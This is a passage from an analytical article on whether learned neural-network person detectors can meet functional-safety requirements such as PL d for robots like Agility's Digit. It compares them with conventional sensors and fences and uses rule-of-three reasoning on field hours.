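Sandven draws too sharp a contrast between deterministic sensors and AI, because a network with frozen weights is also deterministic. Engineers can, however, calculate in advance which objects a scanner or an ultrasonic sensor will miss, and nobody can yet do this for a network.

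NVIDIA and Agility hold that robots are moving into places where fixed zones and fences no longer work, and that AI can protect people there if developers support it properly. Agility says developers have to measure how well the network performs, including why it fails and whether the system detects its failures, and keep monitoring it in service for new conditions and declining performance. But monitoring in service cannot confirm a miss rate as low as PL d requires.

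All these companies have products to sell, and their designs are more alike than their marketing suggests. Agility gave Digit a separate safety controller that steps in when the main software makes a bad decision, and NVIDIA runs the final decision logic on an isolated part of the chip. The main disagreement is over whether other protection may be switched off when a network detects nobody. For a strong robot, the practitioners have the better case at present, because the developers' announcements give no miss rates for people. But ruling out networks altogether goes too far. A network that can only add stops or slow the robot early does no harm if the conventional protection remains complete, and a machine that could cause only slight injuries needs much less evidence.

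### Accidents and near misses

Developers can fairly reply that conventional safeguards also fail, as in the two accidents from OSHA's manual. Technický týdeník reports that technicians in many plants defeat the lock on a fence by removing one half and fixing it to the other, and that a worker can lock the gate without noticing a colleague inside. A camera that watches the whole cell would address both problems. However, these accounts do not show how often such failures happen, so they cannot establish that a learned detector would reduce injuries.

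A clean accident record for a learned detector would prove little either. Technický týdeník reports that Invanta had sold more than 70 units of NeuraSmart, its earlier sensor. If 70 sensors each ran for 4,000 hours in a year, or 280,000 hours in total, without a dangerous miss, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous misses at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly worse than SIL 1 allows. The same sensors would have to run for almost 11 years without a dangerous miss to confirm PL d. Even these figures assume that somebody notices every miss.
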